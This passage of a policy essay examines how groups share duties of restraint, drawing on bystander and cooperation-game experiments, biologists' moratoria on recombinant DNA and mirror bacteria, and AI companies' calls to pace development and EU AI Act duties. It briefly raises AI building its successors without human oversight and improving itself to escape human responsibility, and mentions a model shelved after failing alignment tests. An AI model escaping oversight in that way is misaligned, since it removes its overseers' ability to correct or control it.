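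Because violent attacks are hard to stage ethically, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, analysed street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim, for instance by pulling an aggressor away. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10%. The likelihood of intervention didn't differ significantly between the three cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe.

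This is much better news for victims than the story of the 38 neighbours, but it doesn't refute diffusion of responsibility. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so roughly three-quarters did nothing. People on a street can also see what others are doing, unlike the participants in the 1968 experiment. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of the people who watched a police officer kill Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, notes that there is still little research on how bystanders coordinate or why some interventions succeed and others fail.

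People may also leave a task to whoever seems best qualified. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to help when they identified a more competent bystander. Darley and Latané found no such effect when students thought a premedical student with hospital experience was listening, but they tried this with only five students. The defibrillator result resembles what Politi heard from junior cancer researchers, who left social questions to their leaders.

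A man having a seizure needs only one person to fetch help, whereas at least three of the five laboratories have to hold back. If the laboratories decided independently, and each was as likely to hold back as students who thought they were alone were to report the seizure, at least three would hold back 97% of the time. At the reporting rate for students who thought four others were listening, the figure would be 18%. Laboratories differ from students in an experiment, but the calculation shows why diffusion of responsibility matters more when several people have to act. More bystanders can make up for each one's reluctance if one helper is enough, but not if most of the group has to act.

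### Reaching a target together

Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game in which no player could reach the target alone (*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, 2008). They gave each student in a group of six €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they hadn't paid in. If it didn't, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

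| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 | Expected money left if each pays €20 | Expected money left if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At a 10% risk, the groups were right to ignore the target if they cared only about average earnings. It is more worrying that half the 90% groups failed, most of them narrowly, because every member would have been far better off if all had paid their share. A student who paid too little in the early rounds could hope that somebody else would make up the difference, which is the temptation Cohen described in famine relief.

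*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether groups cooperate when they don't know exactly how much they need to contribute. Groups of ten students had to reach a threshold of total contributions to avoid a catastrophe that would cost all of them money. When they knew that the threshold was 150 units, they usually reached it, and uncertainty about how much the catastrophe would cost made little difference. When they knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed.

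An example with simpler numbers shows why. Suppose that ten players have contributed just enough to be certain of avoiding the catastrophe. Each unit costs its contributor €1, and the catastrophe would cost each player €30. One player considers contributing one unit less. If the threshold is uncertain, every value in the range is equally likely.

| Threshold | Added risk of catastrophe | Expected loss to that player | Expected loss to all ten |
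|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 100 percentage points | €30 | €300 |
| Between 145 and 155 | 10 points | €3 | €30 |
| Between 130 and 170 | 2.5 points | €0.75 | €7.50 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 1 point | €0.30 | €3 |

When the threshold is known, a player who expects the others to pay has no reason to cut back, because saving €1 would cost that player €30. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement" in this situation. But if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, a player who saves €1 loses only 30 cents on average, and the other nine bear the rest of the €3 loss. Each of them can reason the same way, so contributions fall until the catastrophe is certain.

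In this example, a player gains by cutting back whenever the range is more than 30 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line of this kind and tested it in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Groups cooperated when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large, with a sharp change in behaviour around the line. Scientists could therefore help a group cooperate by locating a threshold more precisely, even if they didn't find that crossing it would be any worse. In the example, narrowing the range from 100–200 to 145–155 increases each player's incentive to cooperate as much as multiplying the loss from the catastrophe by ten.

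An uncertain threshold still seems to be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when the damage grows with every unit they fail to contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups also did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players became less likely to give up when the group fell behind. Schwenkenbecher and Collins both expect people with a shared task to respond to one another, and this is some evidence that doing so helps.

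### Leaving something for the next group

In the games so far, players who failed to cooperate risked their own money. Jonas was more concerned with people who can't bargain because they don't exist yet. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which players decide how much to leave for later groups, who have no say. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for another group of five. Otherwise, every later group gets nothing. There is an 80% chance of another group, but the present players gain nothing by leaving units for it.

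When players chose individually, 68% took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but the minority who took more were enough to exhaust most of the pools. Of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group, only 4 survived the first, and none was left by the fourth.

Hauser and colleagues then let each player propose an amount and gave everyone the median, or middle, of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Voting let three restrained players overrule two greedy ones, though it didn't make restraint profitable, and a selfish player would still propose 20. When 68% of players are restrained, a random group of five is entirely restrained only about 15% of the time, but has at least three restrained players about 81% of the time. Voting also reassured people who were willing to take less if others did, because everyone would take the same amount. The proportion of restrained players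 rose to 88%, which gives about 99% of groups a restrained majority.

The vote had to cover all five players to work well. When it covered only three and the other two took what they liked, far fewer pools survived. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations with full voting and 1.5% with partial voting.

A vote may also help a group cope with the kind of uncertainty under which Barrett and Dannenberg's players failed. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023), 415 people recruited online played a similar game. Some knew that the pool would refill if their group took no more than 40 units, and others knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. When the limit was known, 2 of 12 groups preserved the pool without a vote and 28 of 32 did with one. When it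 was uncertain, 3 of 13 did without a vote and 22 of 26 with one. The experiment is good evidence that voting works under uncertainty, but it shows little about the harm uncertainty does, because groups without a vote did so badly even with a known limit that they could hardly have done worse.

Other democratic arrangements may work less well. Climate negotiators act for people at home. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes a version of the game in which 18 players form six "countries" of three. Balmford and colleagues cite later work by Milinski's group as evidence that cooperation can fall when voters elect representatives. A negotiator who gets other countries to pay more may please her own voters even if the group then misses its target.

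### Whom AI developers hold responsible

In these games, every player has a clear part in the outcome, whereas an engineer may write one component of a system that strangers will adapt and sell. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many didn't think it was within their power or part of their job to consider how their systems might cause harm, as guidelines on responsible AI call for. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the finding as engineers accepting responsibility only for the components they directly control. Each engineer's view may be reasonable, since van de Poel and Sand also treat some control as a condition of responsibility. But if engineers check only their own components, harms that arise from combining them will be missed.

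Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 Australian practitioners for *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*. The practitioners kept some responsibility for themselves and assigned the rest to others. They saw themselves as standing between powerful organisations that set the terms of their work, users who did as they pleased with the product, and systems that kept changing after release. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), based on earlier industry interviews, describes developers who wanted to prevent harm but still passed the main responsibility to their users. Even a healthcare AI developer who felt directly responsible for some users' well-being did so.

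More recent interviews suggest that this hasn't changed much. Participants in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), some of them developers, struggled to say who was responsible for AI's effects on society. One described the systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits". Participants most often blamed the data, though one developer objected that his colleagues couldn't use that as an excuse.

Outsiders have less difficulty saying who should act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts who should address each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. The bodies that govern AI also scored highly, while the people affected by the risks mostly received 2 or 3.

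The experts' and the engineers' views may be compatible. The experts rated developers as a category, which includes large companies, and an engineer can agree that her company is responsible for a risk while denying that dealing with it is her job. In that case the company has failed to assign the task. Responsibility can also diffuse between organisations, since companies and regulators that are both rated "highly responsible" can each wait for the other to act.

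The public's judgements may give companies some reason to act. In the scenarios tested for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible for a harm even when an AI system played a leading part in it. They judged a developer who had never run safety evaluations about as harshly as one who had ignored the results for profit. If that is how people react to real cases, a company can't protect its reputation by avoiding tests that might produce bad news. But participants judged the human user less severely when the scenario also included a developer, so naming one more responsible person can reduce the blame placed on another.

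### From students to companies and states

Most people in these experiments were students or online workers, and they had little to lose. Balmford and colleagues offered a maximum bonus of one dollar in their game. They cite research in which the size of the stakes hardly affected behaviour, but tests with small sums can't show what a company will do when holding back might cost it billions. The interviews record what developers think about responsibility, but someone who accepts it in an interview may do nothing about it at work. Support in public surveys may not lead to action either. Jylhä, Duus-Otterström and Bykvist (2026), in *Perceptions and underpinnings of climate justice demands*, found widespread support among 680 Swedes for individual duties to act on climate change, but agreeing with the statements required no sacrifice.

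The threshold result probably transfers best because it depends on incentives rather than anything peculiar to students. A company that considered only its own profits would cut its contribution in the same circumstances, perhaps more readily. The bystander results are harder to apply because a student hears a man choking a few metres away, while a manager reads a report about a possible harm to strangers. The report may not cause the alarm that seems to make people help in dangerous emergencies. But a company, unlike the students, can decide beforehand who must respond.

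Jagers, Harring and colleagues (2019), in *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, warn against extending findings from small groups to global problems. People in larger groups find it harder to watch one another and need representatives, who may pursue their own interests. Causes and effects may be continents or generations apart, and the evidence is often too complicated for participants to judge. Jagers and colleagues conclude that large groups rarely cooperate spontaneously and usually need a third party, such as a state or a trade association, to coordinate them. They also mention successes, including tax collection and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

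Five laboratories are a small group by this standard, closer in size to the fishing villages that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. Those villagers often managed to protect a shared stock of fish by making their own rules. But fishermen can see when the catch is shrinking and who is still fishing, whereas laboratories work in secret and may not know whether it takes two releases or four to cause the harm.

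Hauser and colleagues' results suggest that a binding vote would help if most of the laboratories want to prevent the harm. The researchers also report that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies, but such countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that voting itself helps. No authority can impose a vote on all states as an experimenter can on five players. A government can bind only the laboratories in its own territory, and if two of the five are abroad, they are as free as the two players left out of the partial vote. In the game, those two players could empty the pool, but two laboratories couldn't cause this particular harm by themselves if it really takes three releases.

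## What happened when researchers tried to restrain a technology together?

In Hauser and colleagues' game, an experimenter enforced the vote, but researchers who want a whole field to hold back usually have to start without an enforcer. The SPICE team could cancel its balloon trial by itself, but molecular biologists in 1974, a group of scientists worried about mirror bacteria in 2024 and employees of AI companies in 2026 all needed others to join them.

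### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was one of the pioneers. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how another scientist, Robert Pollack, challenged Berg's work because he feared that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and is widely used in laboratories. Berg hadn't planned to put them there, but he held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

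Berg's restraint didn't stop anyone else. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* new genes for resistance to an antibiotic. Other scientists asked for the materials, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them were planning the kind of experiment Berg had given up. Participants at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy formed a committee led by Berg, so the question went back to the molecular biologists.

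In July 1974, the committee published its answer in *Science*, in a letter by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The eleven signatories wrote on behalf of the Academy's Assembly of Life Sciences. They asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to have a committee study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

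The signatories said they were deferring these experiments and asked others to join them, but didn't make their own restraint conditional on anyone else's. Cohen and Boyer, whose work had prompted the letter, both signed. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, so its end depended on evidence rather than on what competitors did. Berg and colleagues admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

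Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the pause, and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The library is part of the NIH, and its account is favourable. The letter set up no inspections, so nobody can be sure that everyone complied. But the request was modest, covering a few kinds of experiment for what turned out to be about seven months, and a laboratory that complied could do the work later.

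In February 1975, 150 scientists from several countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days they concluded, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should go ahead under strict rules. The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

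The guidelines gave the voluntary effort some force, because the NIH could withhold funding from anyone who ignored them. Researchers could also amend them, and did as experience showed that the dangers were minimal. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but later complained that his colleagues were deferring research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers", as Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism*. His complaint is more persuasive in hindsight, because in 1974 nobody had the data showing that the experiments were safe. Collecting such data was one purpose of the pause.

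A better criticism is that the people who wanted to do the research defined the danger and proposed the rules, and the agency that paid them supervised their compliance. The letter discusses whether the new molecules might spread and make people ill, but not biological weapons, the alteration of human genes, or who would own the results. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists and officials had turned a political question into a technical one about containment.

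One can defend the narrow agenda because the scientists knew how to contain bacteria and might never have agreed about weapons or human genes. But they didn't have to settle even the narrow question by themselves. Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, set up a review board of residents, who had been left out at Asilomar. After the board's review, the city let the research proceed in 1977 under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards.

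In February 2025, scientists marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference with a meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that attendees signed an "entreaty" about mirror life, which, unlike the technology at issue in 1975, nobody could yet make. They asked that nobody create it unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks.

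### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) says scientists might be able to create such life in ten to thirty years.

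In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned against creating mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues' *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* argued that these bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as many of the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check. If the bacteria spread, the harm could be irreversible. Unlike Berg's committee, these scientists had no mandate from a national academy. They relied on their expertise and a 299-page technical report, and asked other scientists to look for mistakes in it.

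Some of them had wanted to create mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, was on a team that received about $4 million in grants in 2019 to work towards it. She told Zadeh that her change of mind was "very gradual". Most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first. Their willingness to give up a long-held ambition makes the warning more credible, though their predictions could still be wrong.

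Adamala and colleagues recommended a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders to say they won't support it. They also wanted controls on certain components that would bring mirror life within reach. But they did not ask for new restrictions on making most individual mirror molecules. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they might make long-lasting medicines. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed the call.

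Like the 1974 letter, the warning makes restraint depend on evidence. But Berg's committee expected the research to resume once scientists had found adequate precautions. Adamala and colleagues think no containment would be good enough, because laboratories have accidents and someone could remove the safeguards from a weakened organism. This raises the worry that nobody could show mirror life to be safe without first making it. Adamala and colleagues reply that researchers can learn a good deal without making it, for instance by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

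### Many statements and no moratorium

Several American funders have said they won't pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. Renaissance Philanthropy, for example, published a statement saying so in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, did less. According to Ireland, it only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit whose advisory committee includes eleven of the warning's authors. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record varied views about the threat. One participant judged that significant evidence was lacking, and another thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. The proceedings summarise what individuals said and don't represent a consensus, so neither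 side can claim the academies' support.

International bodies were more willing to recommend action. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, said that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. According to the United Nations University, the board's brief distinguishes the low risks of mirror molecules from the "extraordinarily high" risks of mirror life that can reproduce.

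None of these bodies can compel a laboratory to do anything, and in February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told him this was disappointing, because a ban on research aimed directly at creating mirror life seemed "completely uncontroversial as a starting point". The scientists who issued the warning don't believe that anyone is now trying to create mirror life. Everyone may therefore be complying, but nobody has yet had to give up something they could make.

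People who would accept Fady's ban still disagree about what to prohibit before that point. The main dispute is over a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that makes proteins in cells. A mirror ribosome could help researchers discover drugs, and Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to build one for ten years. John Glass, who co-wrote the warning, told Zadeh that building one would bring mirror life closer, while Zhu has warned against hasty bans. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel on the subject where one speaker preferred clear, narrow red lines to sweeping frameworks. A narrow line is easier to agree on, but the later it comes in the research, the less work remains for someone who decides to cross it.

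Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, rejects the warning's conclusions. He thinks mirror organisms would struggle to find food and face fierce competition from natural ones. He also fears that restrictions imposed 25 years early could prevent discoveries nobody has thought of, as a ban on the transistor would have prevented the computer. Even so, he suggested at the academies' workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line. Alexander Titus, a computational biologist, complains that a hypothetical doomsday distracts from existing biological threats.

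Experiments can partly test Ellington's point about food and competition, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has listed questions for researchers to answer with grant funding. His point about lost discoveries counts more against broad restrictions than against a ban on making mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues expect few benefits from the bacteria themselves, and say researchers can make the useful molecules in other ways.

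Others want more than voluntary restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as steps towards government action. An article in Think Global Health by supporters of the entreaty argues that scientists' concerns "must now turn into durable policy". Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, wants funders and publishers to enforce the rules because scientific careers depend on funding and publication. She has some evidence that a pause alone may not be enough. When the NIH ended a three-year restriction on certain experiments with dangerous viruses in 2017, several results came out at once, and it seemed to her that work had continued during the restriction.

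Nobody is yet responsible for watching for signs that stronger measures are needed. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Ireland that many people think it is too early to act but haven't said what would show that it was time. She wants clarity about which signs to look for and "whose responsibility it is to look out for them". Until someone accepts that task, funders, academies and governments can each assume that another will give the warning.

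The public has had little part in this. The scientists discussed the danger in small private meetings before publishing it, which was understandable while they were checking whether it was real. Newspapers covered the warning, but the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry and there wasn't one. Even at a large synthetic biology fair in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience at a talk on mirror life had heard of it only briefly or not at all.

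### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some employees of AI companies want to be able to slow down a product their companies already have. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first leading AI developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

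On 28 July, employees of several competing companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They had no public mandate, but they argued that society as a whole might need time to understand and control systems that were helping to build their successors.

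The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary". OpenAI backed the effort in a statement, which Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company said that the world might need to pace AI's progress "at some point in the future", and that it hoped to help build the tools with other laboratories, under the government's lead.

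Restraint here depends on other people as well as on evidence. According to the letter, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Berg's committee had stopped first and then asked others to join, whereas the AI employees asked for a way to make sure everybody stops together.

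Axios calls the laboratories' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if they all stopped. But some of the signatories' comments suggest that they would gladly slow down if their rivals did, like the five laboratories that each wait for two others. If so, the companies may need only a reliable way to see what the others are doing. If each would prefer to continue while its rivals stop, they also need penalties.

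The letter may help with the first of these problems. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. He also wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. The signatories could have gone further and promised to slow down if a stated number of rivals made the same promise. Most had no authority to promise that for their employers, but a chief executive is in a much better position to propose it.

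An agreement among the signatories' employers wouldn't cover everyone who matters. The letter was addressed to one government, but the pressure it describes comes partly from competition between countries. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have different interests. Willison notes that Anthropic didn't sign an earlier letter defending such models, and that it published its own position three days later, emphasising the danger of misuse. People who use AI, or who may lose work to it, had no formal part in the letter.

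### The chief executives' calls

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios later reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

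David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. His suspicion is reasonable because a large company can afford tests and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. It resembles the complaint about Asilomar, where the people creating the risk also proposed the rules. But a rule that suits a company can still protect the public. It would be easier to tell whether this plan protects the public if people with no stake in the companies decided which models it covers and what counts as passing a test.

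None of this had produced a joint slowdown by early December. OpenAI did shelve a model in September, but Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. By shelving it, OpenAI was meeting a duty it would have had even without rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November.

### Why the biologists found it easier

| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
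|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to hold back | Laboratories able to do certain experiments | Anyone who becomes able to create mirror life | A few leading companies and any rivals that could catch up |
| Commercial stakes | Small in 1974 | Small so far | Very large |
| Checking compliance | One agency funded most American work | Funders and publishers can check open research but not secret work | Outsiders need access to the companies |
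| Clarity of the danger | Specific but untested | Specific and severe, but disputed | Many dangers, with no agreed point at which to slow down |
| Restraint depends on | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence and what rivals do |
| Result | A pause of about seven months, then guidelines | Refusals by funders, but no moratorium by February 2026 | Requests for tools and laws, but no joint slowdown |

The number of actors doesn't explain these results very well. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, whereas the 1974 letter asked scientists all over the world to stop. Jagers and colleagues suggest that a small group should find it easier to agree, but that advantage may not matter much when each member expects to lose a lot by stopping.

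Commercial stakes seem more important. Berg's committee acted before much of an industry existed to object. In 1976, after the pause ended, Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products made with recombinant DNA. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria are also acting early. The AI employees are trying to slow a product their companies already depend on, which is the situation Collingridge warned about.

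A clear line probably helps too. Barrett and Dannenberg's players cooperated when they knew where the threshold was, and failed when it could lie almost anywhere. The biologists could name the experiments or the organism they wanted people to avoid. *Pacing the Frontier* names no capability or rate of progress at which companies ought to slow down, so each company can believe it doesn't need to yet. But the line for mirror life is less helpful than it looks, because people arguing over the mirror ribosome disagree about how far short of that line to stop.

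Checking whether everyone is complying may be the hardest problem in restraining AI. The NIH could ask biologists how they were using its money, but AI companies pay for their own training runs and have good reasons to keep them secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in 2025 that methods for verifying claims about advanced AI could reduce tension between countries if the methods were trusted and protected secrets. Without such methods, a company that slows down has to take its rivals' word that they are slowing down too.

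Three cases can't show which of these differences matters most, because they mostly occur together. AI has the largest commercial stakes, the least visible work and the vaguest line, and any one of these might have been enough to prevent a joint slowdown. Two of the cases are also unfinished. The third, recombinant DNA, ended well, but the technology turned out to be much less dangerous than Berg's committee feared, so it might have ended well without a pause. All three attempts also became famous, and cases where scientists quietly failed to persuade their colleagues are much harder to find.

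Mirror bacteria may eventually provide a better test. Glass told Zadeh that he could imagine a drug company announcing that it would build mirror life and keep it perfectly contained. If that happens, funders won't be able to stop the company by refusing to pay for the research, because it can pay for the research itself.

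## Who now has which duties for advanced AI?

No public funder can restrain AI companies, so their duties have to come from laws, contracts and promises. By December 2026, the European Union had binding rules for the most capable models, and California had a narrower law. At the federal level, the United States had voluntary commitments and several bills.

### Duties that move along the supply chain

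The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties to those who make and use AI systems according to their role. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann 2026) distinguishes companies that provide a general-purpose model from those that fine-tune it, build it into a product or use that product in their work. The "provider" has the heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as one that ranks job applicants.

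A company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system that someone else built if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). For example, if a recruitment agency adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants, the agency, not the chatbot's maker, is the provider of the new system. The maker must still give the agency technical documents, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it carry out tests.

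This division is sensible because the agency knows what it wants from the system and the maker knows how it tends to fail. However, a maker has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception protects makers from having to assist customers who ignore their terms, but it also lets makers withhold what they know about failures from the people who may most need it.

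Most of these duties don't apply yet, because amendments in 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. Even then, it may be hard to tell who has which role. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE warns that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. The agency might combine one company's model with another's search tool, and both suppliers might update their products every month.

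### The most capable models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and access to models.

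Reducing systemic risk is a responsibility in Smiley's sense, since the law requires a result and leaves the provider to work out how to achieve it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes one way to achieve it. Companies may sign the Code or show that they comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta declined.

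The Code includes a commitment to allocate responsibility for systemic risk inside the company. It separates four tasks:

- Oversight: a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages risk.
- Ownership: the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- Support and monitoring: another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and watches what they do, but doesn't run research or products.
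- Assurance: internal auditors or outside assessors check whether the arrangements are adequate and report to the board.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must not retaliate against workers who report risks to the authorities. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the nonprofit evaluator METR wrote for an imaginary developer, likewise covers responsibilities, resources and a healthy "risk culture".

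Widder and Nafus found in their interviews that many engineers thought dealing with harm was outside their job, and this commitment addresses that problem by requiring that it be somebody's job. The provision on resources also fits Persson and Hedlund's view that responsibility should come with influence. But a job title doesn't guarantee influence. A chief risk officer who can watch a dangerous project but can't delay it has less control than van de Poel and Sand require.

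### How the EU chose who should act

Maria Hedlund's *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (2022) studied how officials reached the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. She read the main documents from 2016 onwards and looked for three grounds for giving someone a responsibility: having contributed to a problem, benefiting from the technology, and being in a position to act.

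Position was the most prominent ground for assigning duties. In 2020 the Commission wrote that each obligation should go to whoever was "best placed to address any potential risk", and gave developers as its example for the development stage. This is close to Goodin's question about who is best able to help. Hedlund agrees that position is probably the most effective ground, but points out that it also gives developers influence. If they have to build ethics into their systems, they may end up choosing whose ethics to build in. Most developers are men, and a few large companies dominate the industry, so she wants the public to deliberate about the values first.

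Hedlund also found that the risk of AI improving itself and escaping human responsibility gradually disappeared from the documents. The Commission's expert group warned in 2018 that this might happen one day. The group's final guidelines of 2019 added that many people thought it unrealistic, and the 2021 proposal didn't discuss it. Hedlund suggests that politicians prefer problems they can influence during their term, and that the companies represented in the process may have preferred to discuss products they were already making. She adds that officials treated competitiveness as the main goal and ethics partly as a way to achieve it.

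Her study ends before legislators added the rules on systemic risk. The Code now requires signatories to consider the loss of human control over a model, so officials have returned to the subject. They kept the principle of assigning duties to whoever is best placed to carry them out, and again mostly chose the developer.

Hedlund and Persson argue that individual AI experts have a larger forward-looking responsibility than other people because they know more and are often in a position to influence what happens. An expert should make a reasonable effort to foresee effects on safety and democracy, even if neither the law nor a manager requires it. Their example is a programmer whose algorithm keeps people on a website by recommending what they already like. The algorithm works as intended, but users may stop encountering opposing views. (Lazar thinks early critics exaggerated this effect.)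 A programmer who knows about the risk and goes ahead without a good reason is reckless, while one who never considers it is negligent.

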